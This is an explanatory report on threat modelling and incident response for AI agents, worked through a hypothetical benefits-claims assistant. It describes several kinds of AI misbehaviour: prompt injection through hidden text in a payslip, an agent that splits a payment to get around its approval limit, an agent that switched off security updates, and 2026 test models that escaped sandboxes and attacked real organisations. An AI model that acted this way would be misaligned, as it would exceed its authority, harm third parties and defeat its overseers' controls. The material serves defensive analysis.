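| Not given | The assistant does not approve a valid claim within two days (H2) | Its email asking for a missing payslip goes to the applicant's spam folder, and no caseworker gets an alert | Someone floods the upload form, and genuine documents wait for days |
| Given | It approves a claim that the authority has already paid (H1) | The confirmation is late | An intruder blocks the confirmation |
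| Given | It approves a claim from someone who earns too much (H1) | It reads a weekly wage as a monthly one | An applicant hides an instruction in a payslip |
| Too early | It approves a claim before an identity check is complete, and the applicant turns out to be an impostor (H1) | The software treats a slow reply from the checking service as a pass | The impostor applies while the checking service is down |
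| Too long | It continues weekly payments after a resident finds a well-paid job (H1) | The resident tells a caseworker by phone, but the assistant cannot see phone notes | The resident keeps uploading old payslips |
| Correct command, wrongly carried out | It approves a valid claim, but the money goes to the wrong account (H1 and H2) | The resident has changed banks, and the payments system updates account details only overnight | A thief with the resident's password changes the account details |

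The analyst can then turn each unsafe command into a requirement, such as "the assistant must not approve a claim that the authority has already paid". The designers decide how to meet it, perhaps by having the payments system reject a second request with the same claim number.

Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to list unsafe commands even where a safeguard exists, because the safeguard may fail. So a daily cap on unreviewed payments would not remove any rows from the table.

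The first type of unsafe command also covers the agent that switched off security updates to keep a computer running, because it failed to install updates when the system needed them. STPA could reveal this problem, since the analyst has to ask of each command what happens if it is missing.

### STPA-Sec and CAST

STPA-Sec keeps the four steps and adds the possibility of an adversary. In step 4, the analyst asks whether someone could introduce a flaw into a controller's rules, or fake, alter, block or read its commands and feedback. A practical advantage is that one requirement can deal with several causes. For example, if the payments system rejects duplicate requests, the authority is protected whether heavy traffic or an intruder delayed the confirmation.

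STPA-Sec is weaker on confidentiality. *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020) cites researchers who found that the method gave little guidance on deliberate causes and did not adequately cover confidentiality or data exchanges outside the control of a process. A thief could copy the authority's case files without changing any payment command. The authority could list a data leak as a loss, but it would still need to examine where the files go. For this reason, other researchers cited in the paper recommended combining STPA-Sec with threat models based on data flows.

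CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) applies the same reasoning to an incident that has already happened. Leveson and Thomas illustrate the reasoning, though not the full method, with a flight simulator whose pedals kept breaking, although the same pedals did not break in the real aircraft. A real aircraft dips slightly as it comes to a stop, but the simulator did not show this movement, so pilots braked harder and for longer than necessary. The best solution was to correct the software. Investigators who looked only at the parts might have blamed the pilots or bought stronger pedals.

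Suppose the authority discovers that it paid 40 residents twice in January. Investigators who looked only at the slow payments system might recommend a faster one. With CAST, they would also ask why the assistant could not distinguish a slow payment from a lost request, and why the manager's reports counted approvals but not payments. If residents had phoned to report the extra money, the investigators would ask why the caseworkers who took the calls could not suspend the assistant. To answer these questions, they would need records of what information the assistant and the staff had at the time. The agencies warn that an agent's logs can be enormous and repetitive, so the authority should decide in advance what to record.

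### What analysts have found in AI systems

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) applies STPA to a coding agent inside a generic AI company. The paper's control structure has three controllers (a safety and security team, a software engineer and the agent), with the company's code at the bottom. One unsafe command is an order to shut down the agent too late, after it has produced something harmful. The warning may have sat in a queue, or the team may have recognised the danger but taken too long to get a decision. Testing the model by itself would not reveal either delay.

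Carlucci and colleagues also used two related methods. With the first, they checked published plans for missing responsibilities and found that the public documents named someone who could expand an agent's deployment but nobody who could reduce it. With the second, they looked at how ordinary variations in people's work can combine to cause harm. For example, a reviewer who reads the agent's explanation before its code may just confirm the explanation. Over months, people may also come to judge the agent's later work by its own earlier code and tests.

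These findings are plausible, but Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and did not confirm that any of the problems occur in a real company. They recommend that developers check the findings against their actual controls.

Doshi and colleagues went further and turned the results of an adapted STPA into rules that software can enforce. Their analysis of the calendar agent led to two requirements: emails must not reveal private information without the user's permission, and the agent must promptly tell everyone invited when an event changes. The first became a rule that private data must not flow into an email to anyone not entitled to it. The second became a rule that the agent must email every attendee immediately after changing an event. A separate program would check each use of a tool, so enforcement would not depend on the model following the rules.

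Doshi and colleagues tested the idea on a formal model, a mathematical description of the agent and its tools. An analysis program searched every possible sequence of actions up to a fixed length. It quickly found leaks in the model without the rules but none once the rules were added, and the agent could still reschedule meetings and notify people. The guarantee depends on correct labels for private data, and the team had not yet built the software to enforce the rules on a working agent.

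STPA has also been useful for AI systems other than language-model agents. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied it to a sepsis warning system for premature babies, an automatic insulin system and image generators that artists use for storyboards. The four steps worked for all three, but the details needed adapting because the systems differed in opacity, autonomy and the complexity of their outputs. They found that the analysis could reveal hazards that build up from separate problems and could connect each harm to people who could reduce it.

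### Comparisons with other methods

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison with older safety methods, STPA found all the scenarios the others found and many more, at much lower cost. They developed the method, and their handbook gives few details of the comparisons, so independent evidence would be more persuasive.

Sahay, Sepulveda Estay and colleagues (2022) made the most direct comparison with STRIDE in *A Comparative Risk Analysis on CyberShip System with STPA-Sec, STRIDE and CORAS*, applying all three methods to the same model of a ship's control systems. With STPA-Sec, they listed 17 unsafe control actions for just the command to start the pump that fills or empties the ship's balancing tanks. They concluded that STPA-Sec was good at finding hazards in the design and in interactions between parts, but did not show how an attacker would take over a controller. STRIDE was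 good at listing such attacks but did not consider accidents. CORAS, which uses diagrams to show how threats lead to damage, was easy to follow but relied on experts to think of the threats.

The figure of 17 overstates the result. Several entries are causes, such as a hacker or a component failure compromising the engine controller, and the same causes appear under two types of unsafe command. Leveson and Thomas say causes belong in step 4. One group of researchers carried out all three analyses, so what they learned from one may have influenced the others. Their advice to feed STRIDE's threats into STPA-Sec is still sensible, because the weaknesses they describe in the two methods are complementary.

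Two comparisons from the car industry are more favourable to STPA. In a study of wireless software updates, cited in the 2020 paper on data flows, STPA-Sec identified more hazards than a method called CHASSIS, though CHASSIS was better for following information through its lifecycle. *An STPA-based Approach for Systematic Security Analysis* (2020) compares its own STPA-based guideline with EVITA, a method that starts from threats. Every attack method in EVITA matched at least one of the guideline's loss scenarios, and some scenarios had no equivalent in EVITA.

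None of these comparisons involves a language-model agent. For now, the UK NCSC's general advice to examine risk both component by component and across the whole system is reasonable. The benefits authority would need the component analysis to discover that a downloaded model file can run hidden code, and the system analysis to discover the double payment.

### Objections to STPA

The most practical objection to STPA is that it takes a lot of work. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) calls it labour-intensive and describes its cost as the main constraint on wider use, which is hard to reconcile with the handbook's claim that it is cheap. Some of the work is finding out how the system operates. For the insulin system alone, Rismani met monthly with researchers for eight months.

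The amount of work depends heavily on how many things the agent can do. The benefits assistant approves payments, emails applicants and passes claims to caseworkers. Pairing these three commands with the four types of unsafe action gives 12 initial questions. The commands of managers and caseworkers add more, but a small team could manage them all. An agent that can run any program on a computer has too many commands to list one by one, so its analysts would have to group them very broadly. Doshi and colleagues argue for narrow agents partly because precise safety requirements are easier to state for them.

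Language models can also help with the analysis. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) proposes using them to suggest unsafe control actions and loss scenarios. In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT on an emergency braking system and an electricity management system. They found it unreliable without human help, but thought it might outperform human experts if people designed the process carefully. Models have improved a lot since then, so the first finding may no longer hold. But using a model adds another system that can fail. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to an AI tool for safety analysis and finds, among other hazards, that the tool could email a report with unresolved errors and that someone could tamper with a system description to influence the results.

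Another objection is that the results depend on the analyst. Thomas (2024) says in *STPA Scenarios New Approach* that newcomers need training and practice with a qualified instructor to become proficient. Carlucci and colleagues accept that different analysts would probably draw different control structures and find different hazards, but reply that the method makes these judgements visible so that others can check them. This reply is only partly fair. A reviewer can see that a scenario leads to H1 and disagree with the reasoning, but will find it harder to notice a controller that nobody drew. The authority's caseworkers should therefore check the diagram, because they know who phones whom when a payment goes wrong.

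STPA also does not estimate likelihood. It deliberately considers the worst case, so it treats a late confirmation that happens every January the same as an intruder who may never come. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking results by the seriousness of the losses. They also have reason to distrust some probability estimates. A manufacturer calculated that a type of aircraft battery would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. Carlucci and colleagues declined to rank their findings because they had no operational data and did not want to imply false precision. An authority that can fix only three of the six problems in the table would still have to estimate likelihood in some other way, perhaps starting with how often confirmations arrive late.

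It is less clear how well the method suits AI itself. *RL-STPA* (2026) argues that analysts must reinterpret the steps for systems that learn how to act, because the steps were designed for engineered components. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) leaves open whether STAMP is also useful for systems that learn from examples, and warns that people may mistake a passed analysis for proof of safety. STPA partly addresses these concerns because it has never assumed that controllers follow instructions. Leveson and Thomas say so explicitly about pilots and air traffic control, and the same caution applies to a language model.

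A control structure that changes while the system is running is a harder problem. ASD's ACSC notes that agents may create sub-agents and pass tasks along chains that operators can't always see. The diagram from step 2 would then be missing controllers. Carlucci and colleagues point out that replacing the model can also suddenly weaken the protection, because monitoring tuned to the old model may not suit the new one.

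Leveson and Thomas expect analysts to revise their work as a system develops, but nobody can redo the analysis every time an agent creates a helper. The agencies' recommendations suggest a more practical approach of limiting how much the structure can change. Organisations should keep a register of approved agents and regularly compare it with those actually running. They should also stop agents from changing their own permissions, and put time limits on any power that one agent passes to another. The benefits authority could forbid its assistant to create other agents, since processing a claim does not require any. A company that uses a coding agent because it can divide a large task among helpers would lose much more from such a ban.

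## Evidence from incidents, vulnerabilities and tests

The benefits authority can use STRIDE and STPA to identify many ways in which its assistant could fail, but not to learn which of these failures are already happening at other offices. An authority that can fix only some of the problems needs this information, and has to get it from records of software flaws, incident reports, judgements by intelligence agencies, and tests.

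A weakness that attackers could reach is a possible threat, and it becomes an actual one when they use it against a real victim. In August 2026, CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, added a flaw in the Zimbra email server to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. According to SaltyCloud (2026), a software vendor, monitoring groups counted at least 274 compromised servers, while more than 8,200 were still unpatched. The count of compromised servers had been about 155 two days earlier, so attacks were spreading quickly.

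Zimbra isn't an AI system, and comparable counts for AI systems are rare. Researchers have shown that models can obey hidden instructions in documents, so the white text on the payslip is a possible threat. To learn whether anyone is using this method, the authority would have to search its own files for hidden text or hear from an office that had found some. Few offices check for hidden text, so a lack of reports is only weak evidence that it isn't being used.

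### How a case gets into the record

The main public register of software flaws is the CVE list (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). When someone reports a flaw in a particular product, often to the manufacturer, an authorised organisation gives it a number. This works well for a programming mistake that a new version can correct, but poorly for a language model's general tendency to follow instructions in documents, which isn't limited to one version of one product. The benefits assistant would not appear on the list because the authority built it for its own use. A CVE number also doesn't mean that anyone has exploited the flaw, which is why CISA keeps its separate list of exploited flaws.

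The AI Incident Database, which Huwyler used to test a taxonomy, is built from published reports, many of them news stories. Anyone can submit a report, and editors decide whether it describes harm, or a near miss, involving an AI system. Because it relies on published reports, the database is more likely to include harm that the public can see. A faked video of a politician enters the database quickly, while an AI assistant's overpayments to a few hundred residents enter it only if an auditor or journalist writes about them.

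To measure how often people attack AI systems, an analyst must also discard many of the entries. In some, AI is what *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) calls a deceiver, for example when it writes fraudulent emails. Others are failures that the *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (In-Q-Tel, 2026) classes as unintentional, such as discrimination and user error.

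AI companies publish threat reports about what they find on their own services. In *Disrupting the First Reported AI-Orchestrated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025), for example, Anthropic described how a group it linked to the Chinese state used its Claude model against about 30 organisations. Such reports include only cases that the company notices, investigates and decides to publish. They can be very detailed, because the company has the attacker's conversations with the model. But no company can see what happens on a rival's service or a downloaded model. The authority runs a downloaded model on its own servers, so an attack on its assistant would not show up in any AI company's records.

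Governments can require victims to report incidents. CIRCIA, a US law on critical infrastructure, sets deadlines in the statute itself of 72 hours for reporting a serious incident and 24 hours for a ransom payment, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026). *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the rule needed to put the law into effect was still awaiting White House review in November. Meanwhile, CISA has added questions about attackers' methods to its existing form, using the categories of MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue.

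In a controlled test, researchers choose a system, a task and a set of conditions, and record what happens. A test can reveal a danger before it has harmed anyone, and researchers can repeat it with a different model or defence. However, it leaves out anything the researchers didn't think to try, and often the people who would be defending a real network. If an attack succeeds in a test, the result shows what an attacker could do under those conditions, but not that anyone wants to do it.

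### Two landscapes built from data

Most of the threat lists in earlier sections come from expert judgement, but at least two groups of researchers have tried to build a threat landscape from records.

Wang and colleagues took their 529 flaws from the CVE records of 75 prominent software projects for building and running language models. They grouped their 13 lifecycle stages into three layers. The application layer had 50.3% of the flaws and the model layer had 42.7%. The most common causes were poor control of resources such as files and memory (45.7%) and failure to make outside input safe before using it (25.1%). Fixes existed for 56.7% of the flaws, but 8% of those fixes didn't work.

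Batzolis and colleagues say this study has the broadest empirical coverage of the work they reviewed, but object that it merges activities with different threat profiles. Its reliance on CVE records is a bigger limitation. These records describe software flaws, so they can't show how often somebody poisons training data or bribes a person who ranks a model's answers. The small share outside the two largest layers is therefore not evidence that the remaining stages are safe.

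The study is still useful to the authority, whose assistant depends on the kind of software that Wang and colleagues examined. More than 40% of the recorded flaws had no fix, so the authority needs to limit what each component can reach as well as install updates promptly.

Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, combined more kinds of evidence. They extracted 93 threats (26 from MITRE ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 55 from research papers) and added vulnerability data from 854 machine-learning code repositories. "Multi-agent" refers to their method, in which a group of AI agents using a ChatGPT model read over 300 articles and picked out attack methods, weaknesses and lifecycle stages.

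ATLAS did not cover some of the threats found at the time, including theft of commercial language models through their public interfaces and leaks of training data that a model had memorised. The most frequent problems in the code repositories were more familiar: denial of service, failure to check input, and buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. Some of the most severe flaws came from general software such as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system.

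The results on lifecycle stages are hard to use because the abstract and introduction differ. According to the abstract, the dominant attacks fall disproportionately on pre-training and inference, but the introduction lists testing, inference, training and data collection as the most targeted phases, which is most of the lifecycle. The introduction also misclassifies GPT-2, a language model, as a convolutional neural network, a design used mainly for images. An error this basic casts doubt on whether anyone checked the agents' output carefully.

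The mix of sources is also a problem because almost 60% of the threats come from research papers, and researchers write about attacks that are new or technically interesting. Stealing a password to reach a model's weights may do more damage than a clever new jailbreak, but it is unlikely to be the subject of a paper.

### Whether counts show how common attacks are

The number of reports depends on how many attacks occur, how many of them the victims notice, and how many of those they report. Suppose that in one year applicants send 1,000 doctored payslips to benefits offices, which notice one in a hundred and report half of those. Attackers also flood the offices' websites with traffic 40 times. The offices notice every flood and again report half. The record will contain five doctored payslips and 20 floods, so floods will look four times as common, although doctored payslips were 25 times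 as common.

Such counts particularly understate poisoning and hidden instructions, because a successful attack looks like normal operation. Ransomware is easier to count because the attackers announce themselves to their victims.

Vulnerability counts have the same weakness because they depend on how hard people search. The organisation that told ENISA it was finding hundreds of times more flaws had started to use frontier AI tools, and its software had not become worse to the same degree.

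Reporting rules also affect incident counts. When the US rule takes effect, recorded incidents will probably jump even if the number of attacks stays the same. As proposed, it would require organisations to report any incident that meets one of several criteria, including significant operational disruption. Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026) describes warnings from several participants in public meetings that this could overwhelm CISA with reports of little value. A higher threshold would reduce that burden but exclude more of the small failures that could serve as early warnings.

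So counts of reports give a minimum number of attacks but do not show how common attacks are, and they are especially unreliable for comparing different types of attack. A rise in one source is worth investigating if neither its rules nor its readers' ability to detect attacks has changed. For the authority, one detailed report from another benefits office, describing what the applicant uploaded and which check failed, would be more useful than the total for the whole public sector.

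### How an intelligence agency states uncertainty

Intelligence agencies base their published judgements on public and secret evidence, but leave most of that evidence out. Readers can't check the reasoning, so it matters a great deal how the agency expresses its doubts. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) uses a fixed scale that assigns each phrase a range of probabilities: "almost certain" means at least 95%, "highly likely" 80–90%, "likely" 55–75%, "realistic possibility" 40–50% and "unlikely" 25–35%. Without such a scale, one reader might take "likely" to mean 55% and another 90%.

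The NCSC used these terms in *Impact of AI on Cyber Threat from Now to 2027* (2025). Its judgements included these four:

| Judgement | Likelihood |
|---|---|
| AI will make intrusions more effective and efficient, so that cyber threats become more frequent and intense | Almost certain |
| AI tools will give a wider range of states and other groups the ability to carry out AI-assisted intrusions | Highly likely |
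| As more of the UK's technology includes AI, attackers will have more to aim at | Almost certain |
| Fully automated advanced attacks, from beginning to end, will occur before 2027 | Unlikely |

The first judgement has held up well so far. On 30 November 2026, CISA issued an alert about "agentic offensive frameworks", which are tools that let AI agents carry out much of an intrusion. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) reports CISA's conclusion that the tools let attackers work faster and against more organisations, without changing their methods or the flaws they target. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), written to help organisations defend against the same tools, makes the same point in its title. The unskilled attacker in GAO's February case fits the second judgement, though a single case can't show how widely the ability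 has spread.

The judgement about a larger target bears most directly on AI systems and is the hardest to check. More organisations now run agents with access to important systems, so there is more to attack. But for the reasons above, nobody has good figures on how often attackers take advantage of this.

The period covered by the last judgement ends in less than a month. The espionage campaign that Anthropic described in 2025 was consistent with it, because people still made several of the key decisions. In 2026, however, AI models broke into test networks without help and, by accident, into real organisations. The NCSC did not define "advanced attacks" precisely enough to determine whether those break-ins count. Even a clear case would not prove the agency wrong, since events with a probability of 25–35% should happen about three times in ten. A fair check would require counting how often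 the events in many such forecasts happened.

An organisation that took "unlikely" to mean it could ignore the possibility until 2027 made a worse mistake than the agency did, because a one-in-three chance of a very damaging event is usually worth preparing for.

### When models under test entered real systems

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies disclosed that models had left their test environments and broken into real organisations' systems. The companies had been testing how well the models could hack, normally against imitation targets inside a sandbox. According to *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026), many of the companies' own researchers think that hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have gone unnoticed. That number is a guess, but it shows how little these researchers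 trust their companies' monitoring.

In *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (2026), Anthropic examined four of its own cases. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic also faulted the models, judging that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt to hide what they did.

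In a July incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, a Claude model submitted malicious code to a real software project. The institute replayed the scenario for *Investigating Alignment Failures in AISI's Incident* (2026). Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. When researchers asked it separately, the model often answered that such an attack would be harmful. A model's ability to recognise harm is therefore weak evidence that it will avoid causing it.

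These cases add a threat in which nobody intends to harm the real victims, even though the testers did ask for hacking. This undermines a common step in threat modelling, which is to ask who would want to attack an organisation and what they would gain. A model could attack a small charity's server after mistaking it for part of an exercise, even if the charity has nothing worth stealing and might reasonably expect no skilled attacker to target it.

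Alspach (2026), in *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams*, notes that the cases may not apply broadly to businesses that don't test frontier hacking models. That is a reasonable view of the risk from a company's own agents, but a company can be attacked by another's agent without testing any models itself. The executives Alspach interviewed concluded more generally that a business can't assume an AI provider's built-in safeguards will meet its security needs. They sell security products and services, but the evidence supports them on this point.

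### Ten practices for control incidents

The incidents prompted new US guidance in October and have also led the European Commission to prepare investigations. The guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), comes from NIST, CISA and NSA, the US signals intelligence agency. Like NIST's November draft, it uses "super intelligence" for AI. It applies the term to agents made from a generative model and tools, so the term here doesn't mean a system that surpasses people at everything.

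The guidance is voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, although the agencies say it may also suit deployers. The ten practices follow the course of an incident, and the last column shows how they apply to the benefits assistant.

| Stage | Practice | What the benefits authority might do |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls | Let the assistant reach only the systems it needs |
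| Prepare | 2. Build organisational and staff readiness | Name someone who can suspend the assistant, and rehearse doing it |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | Raise an alert if one claim leads to several payments |
| Detect | 4. Validate and secure the monitors | Test the alert, and make sure the assistant can't switch it off |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence | Keep the documents and requests behind each payment |
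| Respond | 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | Block the assistant's login to the payments system |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before restarting | Correct the payment limit and test it |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties | Contact residents who received the wrong amount |
| Report | 9. Notify government | Tell the national cyber agency |
| Report | 10. Share information publicly | Publish an account that other authorities can use |

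The agencies recommend familiar technical controls, such as restricting an agent's access and sending its network traffic through a monitored gateway. Controls more specific to agents include using each test environment only once where possible, limiting communication between agents, and blocking ways for an agent to copy a model's weights. The agencies also advise organisations to design their defences on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit configuration mistakes.

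The agencies also recommend giving agents clear instructions about the limits of a task. The UK replay suggests this is one of the weaker measures, because information about a real victim did not change that model's behaviour. Developers should prioritise a network rule that blocks every address outside an approved list.

Johnson reports that Chris Painter, president of the testing organisation METR, told Congress that companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor models under test, because there are too many records for people to read. Experts told the same publication that combining people, technical controls and AI works best. The guidance also encourages companies to work with independent outside auditors and recommends involving senior executives in decisions to pause or restart a project.

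### What counts as a control incident

The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that neither the operator nor an adversary directed it to take, and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The definition therefore excludes actions that result from prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor. An incident doesn't have to affect anyone outside the organisation.

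A control incident is defined by its source, an AI system, whereas an ordinary cybersecurity incident is defined by its target, an information system. One event can be both, for example when an AI agent breaks into another company's network. An unauthorised financial transaction by an AI system could be a control incident without any hacking.

Suppose the benefits assistant receives a valid claim for £300. It can approve only £200 without a caseworker, and the two-day deadline is close, so it splits the claim into two payments of £150. This would be a control incident if the authority considered it significant. If the payments system had rejected the second payment, the event would be a near-miss, which the agencies define as an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. The white text on the payslip would be neither, because an adversary gave the instruction.

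The distinction helps staff decide what to fix, but they can't always make it at the start. They may see only two payments for one claim, and finding out whether a document contained hidden text could take days. They should suspend the assistant's access without waiting to learn which kind of incident it is.

NSA's press release (2026) gives a simpler and rather different description, referring to significant actions with real-world effects outside the user's intent, such as unapproved network activity, removal of sensitive data and break-ins. Read literally, this could include some prompt injections, since the user did not intend the result, and could exclude an incident that stayed within a test environment. Organisations following the press release would then report different totals from those following the guidance. The agencies have also left a common severity score to future work, so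 "significant" may mean different things to different companies.

### What victims can expect

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, criticises the guidance for leaving victims dangerously exposed. There is a good case for this view. The guidance does advise organisations to set up channels through which outsiders can report an incident, and it lists coordination with affected parties before notification of government. But all ten of its practices are tasks for the organisation that runs the agent. If that organisation doesn't notice the incident, or chooses not to follow voluntary advice, the practices don't help the victim.

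If a model under test at a distant company got into the authority's document store, the authority would see an unknown intruder and have to assume that a criminal had its residents' bank statements. The company would have the records showing which files the model opened and whether copies still existed. An inbound reporting channel wouldn't help much if the authority didn't know whom to contact. A national agency that could receive reports from both sides and match them would help more.

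Smaller victims also need practical help. Zurier quotes Harry Thomas of the security company Frenos on the related problem of attackers who use AI tools. If the FBI sees the same attack at three companies, Thomas wants the fourth to hear about it in time to act. Thomas adds that a worker at a small water utility who gets the alert at two in the morning may have to work out what they can disconnect without cutting off the water.

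Such warnings depend on arrangements for sharing information, which are still being developed. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Information sharing is a continuous exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society so that everyone can learn from problems. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority about a particular event. A company might describe a near-miss to other developers but not to a regulator that could fine it, so fewer near-misses will probably come to light in a country that has only formal reporting.

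More than 400 people took part in a May workshop on incident management. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announced the resulting report in November, lists work still to do on evidence collection, information sharing and the division of responsibility among developers, deployers and users. NIST also plans to update its general guide to incident response. According to Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, existing guides don't deal adequately with systems whose reasons people can't observe and whose abnormal behaviour they can't control. An organisation that can't tell how far a problem has spread may shut down far more than necessary. For the authority, this could mean stopping every benefit payment because of a fault in one type of claim.

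### When a landscape needs revising

The UK AI Security Institute builds imitation company networks and measures how far a model can get into them. Its results show how quickly evidence can go out of date. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a small, weakly defended network. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra Solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest network in every completed run, with no human help. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168, less than a single payment the benefits assistant can approve by itself.

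The April and December networks were different, so the two results don't give a precise rate of progress. A better comparison is with an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which never succeeded on the harder network. The institute had secured that network and had not planted a way in, so success there is more convincing than success on a deliberately vulnerable target.

The test conditions favoured the models. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards against misuse, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The tests therefore do not show that the models could take over a network whose staff were watching and ready to respond. But many small organisations have nobody watching at night, so the absence of defenders in the tests matters less for them than for a bank.

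A landscape that an agency revises once a year could have missed this whole change. A fixed date is useful as a backstop, but it's better to write down the assumptions behind an analysis, together with the evidence that would overturn each one. Besides changes to its own system, which should already prompt a new threat model, the benefits authority might watch for these:

| Assumption | Evidence against it | What to reconsider |
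|---|---|---|
| A long, skilled break-in would cost more than the authority's files are worth | A test in which a model completes one cheaply | Whether an intruder in the office network could reach the payments server |
| Attackers are not exploiting the software around the model | CISA lists a flaw in a component from the authority's inventory | Whether to disconnect the component until a fix is in place |
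| Applicants do not hide instructions in documents | The authority or a similar office finds one that does | Whether unreviewed payments should continue |
| The assistant respects its payment limit | A control incident or near-miss involving a similar agent | Which limits other software should enforce |

Some triggers need stronger evidence than others. A single doctored payslip in the authority's own files is enough to reopen the third assumption. For the first assumption, the authority should check whether the test resembled its own network, especially whether anyone was defending the test network. The release of a powerful new model would be a poor trigger by itself, because developers release models so often that a small office would never finish its analysis.

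Somebody also has to watch for the evidence. The authority could assign each assumption to a named member of staff, but few staff could interpret a report on a simulated network. A national agency could interpret such reports once for everyone and say which common assumptions a new result overturns and which organisations should act. Agencies could also revise single entries in a landscape as evidence arrives, much as MITRE does each month with ATLAS, and do the complete review later.

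## Deciding which threats matter most

The benefits authority can't deal with every threat at once, even with an up-to-date list. ENISA's 2020 threat landscape lists 74. If the authority split a £50,000 security budget equally among them, it would have about £675 for each and would spend as much on fires as on stolen passwords. Lawmakers face a similar choice, because every duty they impose takes staff time away from other protections. Both need to rank the threats, whether by using a grid of likelihood and impact, estimating losses in money, or deciding which attackers a system should withstand.

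### Likelihood-and-impact grids

A risk grid, or risk matrix, has a row for each level of likelihood and a column for each level of impact. Experts place each threat in a cell, and the cell's colour or score gives the threat's priority. A team can fill in a grid in an afternoon without any data, which is probably much of why grids are popular.

The trouble is that one cell covers a wide range of frequencies and losses. Suppose the authority rates likelihood as low (1) for less than once a year, medium (2) for one to ten times a year and high (3) for more than ten. It rates impact as low (1) for losses below £1,000, medium (2) for up to £50,000 and high (3) above that, and multiplies the two ratings. Here is the result for two threats, with invented figures:

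| Threat | Events a year | Loss per event | Grid score | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction in a payslip | 100 | £200 | 3 × 1 = 3 | £20,000 |
| Flood of uploads that closes the service for a day | 2 | £2,000 | 2 × 2 = 4 | £4,000 |

The grid ranks the flood first, although the payslips cost five times as much. A hundred payslips a year get the same likelihood rating as eleven would. If the authority instead counted a year's payslips as one event costing £20,000, the payslips' score would rise to 4, equal to the flood's, although the threat would be the same.

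Cox (2008) found in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that typical risk matrices can correctly and clearly compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. They can do worse than random guessing when frequent events tend to be mild and rare ones severe, a common pattern in security.

Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, repeats an example from Cox's work that uses a US military safety standard. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Both arguably get the highest frequency rating, but each one-ounce leak counts as negligible, so the first machine is rated a medium risk and the second a high one, even though the first loses 52.5 pounds of fuel a week.

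Grid scores also depend on arbitrary choices. *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011) reproduces a US Army grid that weights consequence at 0.6 and likelihood at 0.4, without a stated reason. Wall's formula multiplies the weighted ratings, but the scores in the grid are their sum. The sum ranks an almost certain event with negligible consequences above a likely event with marginal ones, and the product reverses that order. Krisper's more basic objection is that such ratings only give an order, like places in a race, so multiplying "likely" by "serious" makes no more sense than multiplying second place by third.

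Defenders of grids often say they lack the data for anything better. Wall replies that the experts who fill in a grid could help build a numerical model instead. He is partly right, because caseworkers who can call doctored payslips "highly likely" can probably also say whether they expect ten or a thousand a year.

A grid is good enough for a first sort, especially if each band is ten times as large as the one below and the team adds the ratings instead of multiplying them. Even then, two threats in the same cell can differ in expected loss by a factor of almost 100, so the authority shouldn't use the scores to divide its budget.

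### Estimating losses in money

The usual alternative is to estimate what each threat costs in an average year:

expected annual loss = events per year × loss per event

FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk), a cybersecurity method that Huwyler describes, splits risk into how often a loss is likely to occur and how large it is likely to be. Analysts should estimate each as a range, because a single figure doesn't show how uncertain they are.

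Suppose the authority has searched last year's files for hidden text and has a fairly good idea of how often the payslip trick works. It has no such record for the theft of its case files. One adviser expects a theft once in 100 years and another expects one every ten years. These figures are also invented:

| Threat | Events a year | Loss per event | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction in a payslip | 80–150 | £150–£200 | £12,000–£30,000 |
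| Theft of case files, if it happens once in 100 years | 0.01 | £400,000–£600,000 | £4,000–£6,000 |
| Theft of case files, if it happens once in ten years | 0.1 | £400,000–£600,000 | £40,000–£60,000 |

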